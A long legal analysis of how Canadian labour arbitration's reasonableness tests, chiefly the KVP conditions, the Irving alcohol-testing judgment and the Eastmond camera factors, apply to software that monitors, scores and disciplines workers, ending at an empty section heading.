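# Algorithmic management of workers under the reasonableness tests of labour arbitration

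## What algorithmic management is and how labour arbitration works

Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, with or without a human making the final decision. Researchers first studied it on ride-hailing platforms such as Uber, and employers have since brought it into warehouses, call centres, hospitals and banks. Labour arbitration is a much older way of settling disputes between a union and an employer over the terms of work. A neutral arbitrator hears both sides and issues a binding decision, called an award.

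Algorithmic management reaches labour arbitration when a union challenges a tracking system or a dismissal based on its data. Most of the awards come from Canada, where arbitrators ask whether the employer had a legitimate interest in the measure, whether the measure was proportionate, whether workers knew of it, and whether any discipline had just cause, the standard that most collective agreements set for punishing or dismissing an employee. Arbitrators developed these tests for rules that supervisors wrote and enforced. How well do the tests protect workers when software monitors, scores and sometimes punishes them? Which harms do they cover, which do they miss, and does that balance shift as automation spreads?

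### Monitoring, scoring and automated discipline

Monitoring means collecting data about what workers do and where they are, through cameras, location trackers, or records of keystrokes, calls and screens. For example, a delivery company might fit its vans with GPS units that report each stop and its length to a dispatcher.

Scoring turns this data into a number or a rank, such as units per hour, minutes of idle time or a place on a leaderboard. For example, warehouse software might divide each picker's scans by the hours worked, compare the result with an expected rate and post a ranking at the end of the shift.

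In automated discipline, software proposes or issues a penalty, such as a warning, a suspension, lost shifts or dismissal. An attendance program might count late log-ins and draft a warning letter after the third. A manager may read and sign the letter, or the program may send it without anyone reading it.

One system can perform all of these functions in sequence. For example, the van's GPS records a twenty-minute stop, the software marks the driver as below standard, and the driver receives a disciplinary letter. Distinguishing the functions is still useful because a union may object to each for a different reason. It may argue that the employer should not hold the location data, that the standard does not account for traffic and stairs, or that a twenty-minute stop does not prove misconduct.

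Systems also vary in how much they leave to a human manager. In a study for the European Parliament, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) distinguish software that only gives a manager information, software that makes a recommendation for a manager to approve, and software that acts with little or no human involvement. They find that most current systems assist managers rather than replace them. The categories blur in practice, since a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it adds little to the decision.

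Algorithmic management does not require artificial intelligence (AI), since a timer and a fixed threshold are enough to flag a worker. The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) defines it as the use of programmed procedures, with or without AI, to coordinate labour, and treats monitoring as a separate practice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a wider definition, which includes tools that only collect data on workers. The wider definition suits arbitration better because unions often challenge the data collection itself. An arbitrator does not need to decide whether the system counts as AI.

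### How common the practices are

The broadest survey of employers is the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Between June and August 2024, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, all in workplaces of 20 people or more (Stan, *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, 2026). It asked about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States 90% of firms had at least one, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan (OECD, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*). A firm counts even if it only uses shift-scheduling software, so the figures for particular practices are more informative.

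*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) covers the workers' side with a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU member states, conducted in late 2024 and early 2025. The table compares one practice from each function, with the employer figures as Stan gives them.

| Function and practice | US firms | Firms in four European countries | EU workers |
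|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: calls and emails | 55% | 6% | 12% |
| Scoring: leaderboards or rankings | 50% | 7% | 12% |
| Discipline: penalties for poor performance | 67% | 4% | 7% |

The columns measure slightly different things. Managers answered about software that tracks the content or tone of conversations, while workers answered about any monitoring of calls or emails. The 7% in the last row are workers who said a system could cancel or suspend their shifts if their score fell too low, which is narrower than penalties in general. Workers can also report only the systems they know about, so their answers may be underestimates.

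The gap between the United States and Europe is too wide for differences in wording to explain, and it distorts the averages. The OECD puts the use of software to sanction workers at 14% across all six countries, but this is a simple average of the United States at 67%, four European countries that average 4%, and Japan at 1%. No surveyed country is close to 14%. Similarly, 72% of US firms track work speed, compared with 15% in Europe. The OECD classifies this as monitoring, but a measured speed becomes a score once the employer sets a target for it.

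In the EU, milder forms of monitoring are more common. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that employers digitally record the working hours of 37% of workers and the entries and exits of 36%. Employers use cameras to monitor the activities of 14%, and they monitor the computer use of 11%, including keystrokes. About 8% drive vehicles that their employer tracks.

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary widely. De Micheli and colleagues compare surveys from 2024 that put it at 42.3% of EU workers, 51.3% of EU workers and 14.5% of EU firms, and they attribute much of the spread to differences in the questions. One survey asked workers about "a computer programme", while another asked firms about "machines, systems or computers". The figure for Danish workers was 70.1% in one survey and 47% in another. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the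 survey behind the 42.3% figure and reports each function separately. A program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the hours of 10%. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) cite a figure of 42% for EU employers who use AI in staffing decisions, though nearly half of those surveyed distrust it for that purpose.

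None of these surveys covered Canada, so there is no comparable figure for the country with the most arbitration awards on the subject. In Europe, De Micheli and colleagues and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues both report that exposure to algorithmic management is, if anything, slightly higher where a union is present. The association is weak and may only reflect the size of unionized firms, but it does not support the idea that these systems are a problem only in non-union workplaces.

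### From grievance to award

A collective agreement is the contract between an employer and a union that sets terms of work for the employees the union represents. It covers matters such as pay, hours, seniority and discipline. The many matters it leaves out generally fall under management rights, the employer's power to run the workplace and make rules except where the agreement limits it. An employer that installs cameras or a scoring program will usually rely on this power, since many agreements have no clause on the technology. But under the KVP test, six conditions from a 1965 Ontario award, a rule that the employer imposes without the union's agreement must, among other things, be reasonable before it can support discipline.

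A grievance is a formal complaint that the employer has broken the agreement. An individual grievance concerns one worker's treatment, such as a driver's three-day suspension over camera footage. A policy grievance challenges the rule or system itself, so the union can object to the cameras before any driver loses pay because of them. The union normally controls the grievance and may settle or drop it, but it has a legal duty to represent its members fairly. If the two sides meet and cannot resolve the grievance, either can send it to grievance arbitration, a binding private hearing that decides whether the employer broke the agreement. They choose the arbitrator together, or ask the government to appoint one, and usually split the fee.

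Canadian law makes this route compulsory. A 1944 federal order, P.C. 1003, replaced the right to strike during the life of an agreement with binding settlement, and the union researcher Sentes recounts that most provinces passed laws on that model after the war. A Canadian union therefore cannot lawfully strike over a new tracking system in the middle of a contract and has to file a grievance instead. In the United States, this arrangement comes mostly from the contracts themselves, in which unions promise not to strike and employers agree to arbitrate.

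Who bears the burden of proof depends on the dispute. When an employer has disciplined or dismissed someone, it must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker did what it alleges and that the penalty was justified. In most other grievances the union must prove the breach. The union also brings challenges to monitoring, but arbitrators who weigh privacy against business need generally expect the employer to supply evidence of the need, because only the employer has it. Arbitrators can also order a party to produce relevant documents, which is important when the evidence is a vendor's log.

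An arbitrator who upholds a grievance can declare that the employer broke the agreement, order it to stop, and award compensation, but may not rewrite the agreement. The arbitrator can also reinstate a dismissed worker with back pay. Ontario's *Labour Relations Act, 1995* lets the arbitrator replace a penalty with a lighter one, unless the agreement fixes a specific penalty for the offence, so many discipline cases end with a shorter suspension and neither side winning outright.

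Arbitration can be slow. Jesin (2026), an Ontario award on six grievances by one worker at the waste company Stericycle, lists seven hearing days between May 2022 and April 2026 and was issued in June 2026.

Courts rarely intervene after an arbitrator has made an award. Since *Vavilov*, a 2019 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada, a judge reviewing an award normally asks whether it was reasonable, not whether the judge would have decided the same way. *Workplace pressure tactics don’t always warrant protection as freedom of expression*, a commentary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes a case in which the court upheld a finding of insubordination because it was a possible rational outcome with intelligible reasons. A Nova Scotia judge who upheld an arbitrator's dismissal of four grievances called labour arbitration "a specialized and distinct field of law". American courts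 defer at least as much, and will generally enforce an award that draws on the collective agreement even if they think the arbitrator misread it.

Arbitrators must follow the higher courts, but other arbitrators' awards are persuasive, not binding. Arbitrators cite earlier awards at length and give weight to a line of similar decisions, particularly where an earlier award interpreted the same clause between the same parties. An arbitrator who departs from a settled line without explaining why gives a reviewing court a reason to set the award aside. Still, two arbitrators can reach opposite conclusions about similar workplace cameras, and both awards can stand.

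### Obey now, grieve later

A worker who thinks an order breaks the agreement must usually follow it and complain afterwards. The Ontario arbitrator in HR Reporter's *Workers' suspensions for refusing overtime reduced by Ontario arbitrator* called this a "foundational principle" that protects productivity and the employer's authority. Refusal is insubordination, and the British Columbia health union HSABC lists what the employer must show: an instruction, clear communication of it by someone with authority, and a clear refusal. The list does not require the instruction to be a good one. In a well-known defence of the rule, Harry Shulman, an American arbitrator at Ford, wrote in 1944 that an industrial plant "is not a debating society", a line still quoted by the American postal workers' site Letter Carrier Connection.

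The rule has few exceptions. The Alberta public-sector union AUPE advises its stewards that a worker may refuse an order that is illegal or endangers health or safety. The Ontario arbitrator added cases in which the grievance process cannot provide adequate relief. The rule can also bind the employer. Nelligan Law's *‘Obey Now, Grieve Later’ Principle Applies to Management* describes a 2015 Canada Post case in which the company had agreed to get the union's approval before cutting a post office's Saturday hours. The arbitrator held that it could not cut the hours first and argue later.

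Under this rule, a worker who is told to carry a tracking device must usually do so while the grievance proceeds, and her employer can discipline her for refusing even if an arbitrator later rules against the device. The employer collects data in the meantime, and although an arbitrator can order it to delete the records and pay damages, the monitoring can't be undone. Unions' argument for an exception is strongest when the employer demands a fingerprint or face scan, because a later award cannot fully restore what the worker gave up. Arbitrators' power to halt a system before the final award varies by province.

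### Interest arbitration and non-union arbitration clauses

Interest arbitration sets the terms of a new collective agreement when bargaining fails. Canadian provinces mostly reserve it for workers who may not strike; in Ontario these include hospital staff, police officers and firefighters. The arbitrator tries to reproduce the contract the parties would have reached through free bargaining, using agreements at similar workplaces as a guide. A union can therefore ask an interest arbitrator for a new clause that limits monitoring, which a grievance arbitrator has no power to write. But interest arbitrators are cautious about novel terms and tend to want proof of need from the side that proposes them.

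The arbitration clauses that many non-union workers sign when they are hired have little in common with either process except the name. The employer writes the clause, which sends claims the worker could have taken to court, such as those over unpaid wages or discrimination, to a private arbitrator. In the United States such clauses often bar group claims, a practice the Supreme Court upheld in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). But in *Uber v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce a clause that required an Ontario driver to pay about US$14,500 in fees to begin an arbitration under Dutch law. A worker in one of these hearings has no union to bring the case and normally no just-cause protection, and the arbitrator applies the individual contract and the general law.

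## When an employer's own rule is reasonable

The KVP test comes from a dispute over small debts at a logging camp. Raoul Veronneau had worked for the KVP Company for about eight years and was a mechanic at its camp at Ramsey, Ontario. In October 1963 the company announced on its camp bulletin boards, in English and French, that from December 1 it would discharge any employee for whom it had to process more than one garnishee, a court order that makes an employer pay part of a worker's wages to a creditor. Between January and June 1964 it received three against Veronneau: $7.99 for a doctor, $43.55 for a hospital and $23.80 for another doctor. It dismissed him on June 24. In *Lumber & Sawmill Workers’ Union, Local 2537 and KVP Co. Ltd* (1965), a three-member arbitration board, with one member disagreeing, ordered the company to take him back with full pay for the lost time and no loss of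 seniority.

Veronneau's supervisors had tried to keep him. The notice called for dismissal at the second order, but the mechanical supervisor, Chapman, did not tell the logging superintendent about the first because he did not want to lose a good mechanic. The superintendent told Veronneau to consolidate his debts and offered him time off to see a lawyer. Veronneau replied that he was not sure the hospital debt was his, since most of his brothers' first names also began with R. The third order arrived while he was on two days' leave. The writer of the dismissal letter felt "compelled by Company policy" but misstated the limit as two orders.

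The company used no software, but the rule worked mechanically. Staff counted court orders, and the count decided the outcome. The notice did not require anyone to check whose debt it was or how well the employee did his job. The only discretion came from a supervisor who did not report the second order to the superintendent. A program that tallied the orders would have reported it, and Veronneau would probably have lost his job three weeks sooner.

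### The six conditions

J. B. Robinson, who chaired the board, reviewed 17 years of awards and drew from them six conditions that a rule must meet if the employer introduces it alone and the union does not later accept it. The test does not apply to rules that the two sides negotiate, and an arbitrator will not interfere with a penalty they have agreed on for a breach.

| Condition | What it prevents | Veronneau's case |
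|---|---|---|
| The rule must not be inconsistent with the collective agreement | Taking back by notice what the employer conceded in bargaining | Failed: dismissal wiped out the seniority that the agreement protected |
| It must not be unreasonable | Heavy penalties for things that matter little to the business | Failed: the company gave no evidence of what the orders cost it |
| It must be clear and unequivocal | Punishing workers who guessed wrongly what the rule covered | Met |
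| The employer must bring it to the affected employee's attention before acting on it | Secret rules and rules applied after the fact | Met: he could not read, but co-workers had told him |
| If the employer relies on it to discharge someone, that employee must have had notice that a breach could lead to discharge | Dismissal for something the worker took to be minor | Met: the notice named the penalty |
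| The employer should have enforced it consistently since introducing it | Singling out one worker under a rule that others break freely | Not disputed: his was apparently the first dismissal under it |

The company had therefore announced its rule properly, but it still lost. It argued that the rule made its operations more efficient, but it presented no evidence of the time or money the orders took up. It had processed five against Veronneau in about 14 months, which Robinson thought could have taken only minimal clerical work. The rule imposed the heaviest penalty available to correct an annoyance that had no real connection to production or discipline. Veronneau had also not defied anyone, since his creditors had obtained the orders without his knowledge or consent.

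Robinson also judged the rule as written and gave the company no credit for its supervisors' patience, because a worker could not insist on leniency that the company extended as a favour. The wording helped him distinguish a 1951 award, where another board had approved of a company's garnishee policy. Under that policy a worker received a direction, then a last warning, and was discharged only if his explanation warranted it. A manager could also take account of his seniority and performance. KVP's notice, by contrast, said "will be discharged". Robinson quoted an earlier arbitrator, Judge Cross, who had advised employers to write that a worker "will be liable to" a penalty, so that they could still accept a reasonable excuse.

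This reasoning applies to automated discipline. Suppose an employer uses a program that suspends workers at their fifth late log-in, then tells the arbitrator that managers usually step in when there is a good reason. If the policy gives workers no right to that review, the employer is relying on the same kind of favour that Robinson disregarded.

Software makes the sixth condition easier to meet, since a program can apply the same limit to everyone, while human enforcement is often less consistent. *Injured worker fired for not meeting standard, reinstated by arbitrator*, in Canadian HR Reporter, describes a British Columbia case in which the employer had imposed a production standard on its own and had not enforced it consistently. But Cross had warned that applying rules without regard to circumstances "would certainly result in injustice to employees", and Robinson adopted the passage.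 An employer can be consistent and still consider circumstances by applying the rule to everyone and deciding the penalty case by case.

Arbitrators still object when an employer skips the second step. In April 2026 one arbitrator replaced a British Columbia warehouse worker's dismissal with a two-day suspension, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Fired over productivity targets, 30-year warehouse worker back at work*. The arbitrator faulted the employer's mechanical approach to its productivity standards, according to HR Law Canada's *Warehouse worker on retirement transition plan reinstated after being fired* (2026).

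Even a rule that meets all six conditions does not bind the arbitrator. The employer must still show just cause for the penalty in each case. As a second ground for its decision, the KVP board held that dismissal was unjust for a man with Veronneau's length of service and good record, even if the company had been entitled to make the rule.

Delay can weaken a union's challenge. Robinson noted that the company had brought in the rule six or seven years after hiring Veronneau, and that the union had objected at the first dismissal. He suggested that if the company had applied the rule openly for years without protest, it could have argued that the union had implicitly accepted it. A union that has long known about a scoring limit and never grieved it may face the same argument.

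### Random alcohol tests at a paper mill

Arbitrators widely adopted the test, and from 1990 appeal courts in Ontario, Prince Edward Island, Newfoundland and Manitoba endorsed its core requirement that a rule backed by discipline be reasonable as well as consistent with the agreement. The leading judgment is the Supreme Court of Canada's *CEP, Local 30 v. Irving* (2013), known as *Irving*. It concerned a paper mill in Saint John, New Brunswick, with hazardous chemicals, high-pressure boilers and high-voltage lines. In 2006 the company adopted an alcohol and drug policy without negotiating it with the union. Each year it would give unannounced breath tests to a randomly chosen 10% of employees in jobs it classed as safety-sensitive. A blood alcohol level above 0.04% could lead to dismissal, and refusing the test was grounds for immediate dismissal.

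A computer program that a contractor ran off-site picked Perley Day, a millwright who had not had a drink since 1979, for a random alcohol test. He tested at zero, and the union filed a grievance. It challenged only the random tests, not the company's power to test workers after an accident or on reasonable suspicion.

The company had recorded eight incidents of drinking or impairment at the mill in 15 years, and no accident, injury or near miss connected to alcohol. By the time of the hearing, the policy had run for 22 months without a positive result. The company argued that the policy deterred drinking, but its expert witness had no information about this mill. A majority of the arbitration board thought the clean results were equally consistent with a workforce that had no drinking problem.

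The board's majority found that the safety gains ranged from uncertain to "minimal at best". It weighed them against a significant intrusion on privacy, since a worker had to go to the testing station at once and give a bodily sample or face severe punishment. It struck down the random tests as unreasonable under KVP. A judge then set the award aside because the mill was dangerous, and the New Brunswick Court of Appeal went further, holding that an employer in an inherently dangerous workplace can impose random testing without evidence of an alcohol problem. The Supreme Court restored the award by six votes to three.

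Justice Abella's reasons for the majority can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. An employer may discipline employees only for just cause.
2. A rule that the employer imposes alone and backs with discipline must therefore be reasonable. Otherwise the employer could write an unreasonable rule and treat every breach of it as cause.
3. Where such a rule affects privacy, it is reasonable only if the need for it outweighs the harm to privacy. Arbitrators call this the balancing of interests.
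4. A dangerous workplace strengthens the employer's case but does not decide it. Arbitrators had allowed random testing only where the employer showed a problem at that workplace.
5. At this mill the board found uncertain to minimal gains and severe harm to privacy.
6. The company had therefore exceeded its management rights.

The fourth premise concerns past awards, and Abella could find only two that had upheld random alcohol tests. In one, from an Imperial Oil refinery, a survey showed that 2.7% of employees in the plant operations group had experienced near misses in the previous year because of drugs or alcohol. In the other, from Toronto's Pearson airport, witnesses from both sides had seen employees drinking on the job or had found empty containers. Arbitrators had rejected random testing on railways and in chemical plants where there was no such evidence.

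Abella agreed with the board, though as a reviewing judge she needed only to find its decision reasonable. She did not rule out random testing where it is a proportionate response to real safety concerns, or where employers negotiate it with the union.

### The dissent

Justices Rothstein and Moldaver, joined by Chief Justice McLachlin, accepted the KVP test and the balancing of interests but objected to how much evidence the board had demanded. They argued that when arbitrators have settled on a standard, unions and employers are entitled to expect the next arbitrator to follow it or explain why not. Since 1991 arbitrators had required evidence of "a" problem with alcohol in the workplace. The board had looked for a "significant" problem, or in a signed draft of the award a "serious" one, and had given no reason for requiring more.

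The board had also complained that the company did not connect the drinking to accidents, injuries or near misses. The dissenting judges called that requirement "patently absurd" at a plant where a failure could harm people far beyond its gates. The Imperial Oil refinery award had expressly allowed an employer to act without waiting for a serious incident. The last recorded incident at the mill came only three weeks before the policy began, and the dissenting judges thought the mill's history resembled evidence other arbitrators had accepted.

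The board had inferred from the 10% testing rate that management itself did not think the risk was high. The dissenting judges thought the rate showed how much testing the employer needed for deterrence, and that a low rate can be enough. If arbitrators treated a low rate as a sign of low risk, they reasoned, employers would have a reason to intrude on more people by testing them. They also doubted that private bargaining adequately protects the public, who take no part in it, but left any change to the legislature.

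The objection to the causal link is hard to answer, and the majority did not answer it directly. It chose instead to read the award as a whole, without a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error". The dissent is less persuasive on the wording. An arbitrator who must weigh a measure's benefit against its harm has to consider the size of the problem, because solving a small problem brings a small benefit. Evidence of "a" problem makes sense as a minimum for reaching the weighing stage, but it cannot settle the result. Still, the dissenting judges were right that employers need to know in advance roughly how much evidence is enough, and the majority gave them little guidance beyond the two successful examples.

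Both sides agreed that the employer had to justify its policy. The law firm Bennett Jones advised employers in *The Supreme Court of Canada Provides Guidance on Random Alcohol Testing* (2013) that they would need some evidence of a problem even in safety-sensitive workplaces.

### From breath tests to software

Random testing and workplace software both apply to workers who are not under suspicion. On the majority's reasoning, an employer that tracks all its workers and disciplines them based on the results should expect to have to show a problem at its own site. A vendor's figures on how much theft or idling its product prevents elsewhere would have the same weakness as the expert's evidence on deterrence. Hiring an outside firm to run the system should not help the employer either, since a contractor's program selected Day for testing and neither the majority nor the dissent treated that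 as reducing the employer's burden.

The comparison with *Irving* is weaker when it comes to the intrusion on workers. The board in *Irving* found the intrusion severe partly because the test took something from the worker's body. A log of warehouse scans takes nothing from the body and may record only work. But a safety-sensitive employee at the mill faced roughly a one-in-ten chance of a random test each year, while a scanner or an in-vehicle camera can run for the whole shift. Arbitrators have to decide how to compare a brief physical intrusion with a mild but continuous one, and there is no formula for this in *Irving*.

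The employer has to satisfy KVP even where little privacy is at stake. The company lost Veronneau's case, which had nothing to do with privacy, because it had attached a drastic penalty to a minor matter. A union can make the same complaint about a program that recommends dismissal over a few minutes of idle time.

### Whether a threshold in a program is a rule

The six conditions apply to rules, but neither Robinson nor the Supreme Court had to define a rule, because KVP had posted its rule on a bulletin board and the mill had a written policy. In management software, a limit may exist only as a setting. For example, a warehouse system might count ten minutes without a scan as idle time and draft a warning after the third such gap in a week, while the company's handbook might say only that employees must work diligently.

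An employer can argue that the software's setting for slow work is not a rule. Supervisors have always judged privately how slow is too slow, and nobody called that a rule. On this view, the software only shows a manager where to look, and the worker loses nothing because an arbitrator will review any resulting discipline for just cause.

The union replies that the effects matter more than the form. In a 1951 award that Robinson relied on, the arbitrator Bora Laskin described company rules as "merely an advance indication" of how the employer proposed to use its disciplinary powers. A setting that produces a warning at the third gap fits that description, except that nobody has told the workers. If secrecy took the setting outside the test, an employer could escape the duty to give notice by not giving it. The passage that Abella quoted from the Ontario Court of Appeal also supports the union,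 because it covers "all company rules with disciplinary consequences".

The union has the better argument where crossing the limit regularly leads to discipline, and the employer has the better one where it only leads a manager to look into the case and decide on other evidence. Some systems fall in between because a manager formally decides but signs nearly every letter the program drafts. In those cases, an arbitrator would do well to check how often managers approve the drafts. If they have approved 98 of the last 100 warnings, the limit is working as a rule, even if the employer calls it something else.

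Arbitrators already apply KVP to productivity limits that the employer has announced, as with the monitoring policy at a British Columbia liquor warehouse discussed in BCGEU's *Clarification and next steps re productivity monitoring policy arbitration decision*. But they may also treat a number as a performance standard. In an award summarized by MacLean (2012), an employee received letters when she fell below a threshold that the letters never stated. The arbitrator saw potential for confusion but found none in her case, because she testified that she understood the threshold. The arbitrator also considered whether the employer had given her reasonable supervision and a reasonable opportunity to meet the standard.

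Those questions are about whether a worker can do the job, and the KVP conditions do not include them. The label therefore affects what each side has to argue. If the number is a rule, the union can attack its reasonableness, clarity and how the employer has enforced it, and can bring a policy grievance before anyone is disciplined. If it is a performance standard, the dispute is more likely to be about one worker's training, ability and chances to improve.

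Treating a setting as a rule raises a further difficulty, because settings change. Suppose an update shortens the idle limit from ten minutes to six while the handbook stays the same. Conduct that was allowed before the update now leads to a warning, so on the effects view the employer has introduced a new rule and must give notice again. Small technical choices can cause long disputes even when discipline is not at issue. Between 2003 and 2014 the postal workers' union filed sixteen grievances over how Canada Post should count part-days of absence, including whether its software should round the daily totals up or down. Some systems have no fixed limit, because a statistical model combines many signals into one score. An employer that uses such a score to discipline people may be unable to state its rule, which makes the condition of clarity very hard to meet.

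The remaining dispute is over who must prove that a rule exists. In *Irving*, the dissent stated that the employer bears the burden of justifying its rules, and the majority upheld an award that had faulted the company for failing to do so. But an employer has nothing to justify until someone shows that a rule exists. This is a small obstacle in a discipline case, because the employer will have to explain what led to the discipline. In a policy grievance, the union normally bears the initial burden, but the employer or its vendor holds the algorithm's settings. The union may have only warning letters and the scores that preceded them.

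A workable approach would be for the union to show that discipline regularly follows a certain score, and for the employer then to disclose and explain the setting. This is possible because arbitrators can order documents. KVP and *Irving* do not require it, however, since in both cases the employer had published the rule itself.

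## What counts as a legitimate interest

An employer that has to justify a rule or a monitoring system must first identify the legitimate interest it serves, meaning a real business purpose such as safety or preventing theft. The stated purpose must be the employer's actual one, so a camera described as a safety measure fails if managers mainly use it to check on breaks. The need must also exist at that workplace, and the mill in *Irving* lost on this point.

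Mondaq's *Sex Lies and Videotape Good Evidence* lists seven factors for judging workplace cameras, beginning with the reasons for the surveillance, and explains that privacy prevails if the two sides weigh equally. When employers lose, their purpose is usually one that any business might have, but the arbitrator finds too little evidence that it matters at that site, or too weak a link between the purpose and the measure. Few lose because the purpose itself is improper.

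### The four questions in *Eastmond*

A common way to test an employer's purpose comes from a dispute over six cameras that Canadian Pacific Railway (CP) pointed at the entrances and exits of a maintenance building in its Toronto yard. CP wanted to reduce vandalism and theft, limit its liability for property damage and protect staff. Erwin Eastmond, a unionized employee, complained under PIPEDA, the federal privacy statute that covers railways.

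In *Employee objects to company's use of digital video surveillance cameras* (2003), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked four questions about Canadian Pacific Railway's cameras and recommended that the company remove them. In *Eastmond v. Canadian Pacific Railway et al* (2004), Justice Lemieux of the Federal Court asked the same questions and found for the railway. The questions came from labour arbitrators, according to the legal blog post *Significant FCT case* (2004), which reproduces much of the judge's reasoning.

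| Question | Privacy Commissioner | Federal Court |
|---|---|---|
| Is the measure demonstrably necessary to meet a specific need? | No: the vandalism was minor and showed only the potential for a problem | Yes: CP identified numerous past incidents |
| Is it likely to work? | Not shown: the warning signs might explain why incidents had stopped | Yes: incidents had stopped, as they had at another CP site |
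| Is the loss of privacy in proportion to the benefit? | No: staff might feel watched even when nobody was watching | Yes: nobody viewed a recording unless there was an incident |
| Is there a less intrusive way to do it? | CP had not evaluated any, such as better lighting | No: fences and guards would cost too much or disrupt the yard |

The first two questions establish the interest, and the other two concern proportionality. The Commissioner and the judge disagreed on all four, partly because CP gave the court much more evidence. According to the law firm Emond Harnden, the Commissioner had heard about two incidents of vandalism and two in which women on staff felt vulnerable.

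They also drew opposite conclusions from the same quiet period after CP installed the cameras, and the clean tests in *Irving* were ambiguous in the same way. Events before the monitoring began are therefore better evidence. Justice Lemieux was less strict about this than many arbitrators. He thought Eastmond put too much emphasis on past events because the cameras were there to prevent future ones.

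The judge's reasoning transfers poorly to software that analyses everything it records. CP erased its recordings after 96 hours, and he held that the railway collected a worker's information only when an official watched the footage to investigate an incident. When a program examines every frame as it arrives, no footage goes unwatched in that sense. He also relied on the cameras not measuring anyone's work.

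### Safety, legal duties and theft

Arbitrators readily accept safety as a purpose, then look for a link between the danger and the device. OHS Insider's *Use of Cameras in Manufacturing Facility Was Reasonable for Safety* describes the 2015 *Kadant Carmanah* award, in which a manufacturer was allowed to keep its plant cameras because it had no ulterior motive and used them only to investigate past safety incidents and infractions. HRD's *Not everyone wants the latest tech?* reports that Innocon, a concrete company, successfully defended cameras in its truck cabs as a response to safety concerns raised by the transport ministry. Such a warning from a regulator is strong evidence because it comes from outside the company and concerns the company's own trucks.

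An employer that cites only a general concern about safety can lose. HR Insider's *Watching Out for Privacy Limitations on Employer Video Surveillance* describes arbitrator de Aguayo's award on cameras in vehicles that carried workers on logging roads. She asked whether the safety concern was genuine and directly linked to the cameras, how the employer used them and whether it had alternatives. In what appears to be the same case, the employer could point to six safety reports in five years, most about vehicle damage, according to CLAC's *In-Vehicle Surveillance Cameras*. The arbitrator concluded that the employer's true purpose was to monitor employees and possibly discipline them. She awarded each employee $4,000 for the breach of privacy, according to Canadian Lawyer.

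An employer can rely on a legal duty instead of evidence of a problem, but only as far as the duty extends. *Hydro One Inc. and Power Workers' Union* (Stout, 2026) dealt with background checks at Ontario's largest electricity transmission and distribution company. Reliability standards for the North American grid require the company to verify the identity and check the criminal history of staff with access to critical systems. Hydro One went further and screened every employee, with repeat checks every seven years. By the union's count, nearly 70% of its members at the company had to undergo credit checks.

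The union accepted the checks that the standards required, and Stout struck down most of the rest. The company's examples included a student employee who turned out to be recruiting for ISIS, but the company had no evidence that he belonged to the union or did anything dishonest at work. Most of the threats it described came from outsiders, job applicants or new hires. Stout thought existing employees were different, because the company already knew their records and a worker who refused a check risked her livelihood, while an applicant could walk away.

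Hydro One also relied on broader laws, including Ontario's duty to take every reasonable precaution to protect workers. Stout answered that such duties fall on every employer and require only reasonable steps, so the same balancing applies. An employer that says health and safety law requires its tracking system should therefore have to cite a provision that requires it. But Stout also faulted Hydro One for not showing that tighter access controls and more monitoring would fail to protect its systems. Employers may quote that passage to defend software that logs what staff open, since he treated monitoring as a milder alternative to background checks.

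Duties to clients can also support monitoring. In a December 2024 award on Rideauwood, an Ottawa addiction treatment centre, arbitrator Randi Abramsky accepted that the employer had to protect client information and could monitor work calls, emails and computer use. According to Lancaster House's *Some aspects of employer's electronic monitoring policy were reasonable, others not*, she found the employer's interest in personal use of the same laptops much weaker. Staff were allowed personal use outside working hours, when the software kept running, but the employer's main reason for monitoring applied only to work.

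The evidence an employer needs to justify surveillance or searches for theft depends on how many people it wants to watch or search. According to Stout's summary of the older cases, an employer could search one worker's belongings on reasonable suspicion, but could search everyone at random only if the workplace had a theft problem and milder measures had failed. Visible cameras in shared spaces are easier to justify. In an award described in Mondaq's *Video Surveillance in the Workplace*, an employer kept its lunchroom cameras, which had also helped it investigate a fight between employees, but had to tell staff more about who could see the recordings and why.

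### Customers, efficiency and time-keeping

Employers record calls and deliveries partly so that they can answer complaints. This is easiest to justify when the record covers little beyond the disputed transaction. Abramsky thought it reasonable for Rideauwood to record the content of business calls if it told staff. Protecting a company's general reputation is a weaker reason. Mondaq's *Video Surveillance and Employee Privacy* describes a company that filmed workers catching chickens without telling them that it might show customers the footage. A provincial privacy regulator found that the filming would have been unreasonable even as a way to deter improper conduct, because the company had not first considered training or spot checks.

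Efficiency is a legitimate interest, but on its own it rarely justifies an intrusive measure. When an internet service provider used cameras to monitor its staff, a federal assistant privacy commissioner recommended that it remove them. According to Canadian HR Reporter, she thought productivity was unlikely to be an appropriate reason for video and audio surveillance, and she objected to monitoring everyone to deal with problems caused by a few. Her findings do not bind employers or arbitrators.

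Employers need less evidence to justify milder measures. In a case reported in Canadian HR Reporter's *Employer has right to monitor company vehicle use*, the elevator company Otis installed devices in its vehicles to detect personal use. It had rarely disciplined anyone for this and could not reliably tell how common it was, but a labour board accepted the devices. The devices measured the operation of the company's property, and Otis had left their GPS function switched off.

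Employers hardly need to prove a problem to justify time-keeping, since they cannot pay people correctly without knowing their hours. The dispute is usually about the type of clock. *Push for facial recognition tech sparks union fight at B.C. non-profit* (Wilson, 2026) describes a decision, reported in 2023, that approved a fingerprint clock at a British Columbia sawmill run by the lumber company Canadian Forest Products. The company stored an encrypted template instead of fingerprint images and told the union and staff in advance.

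### Why safety needs less evidence than efficiency

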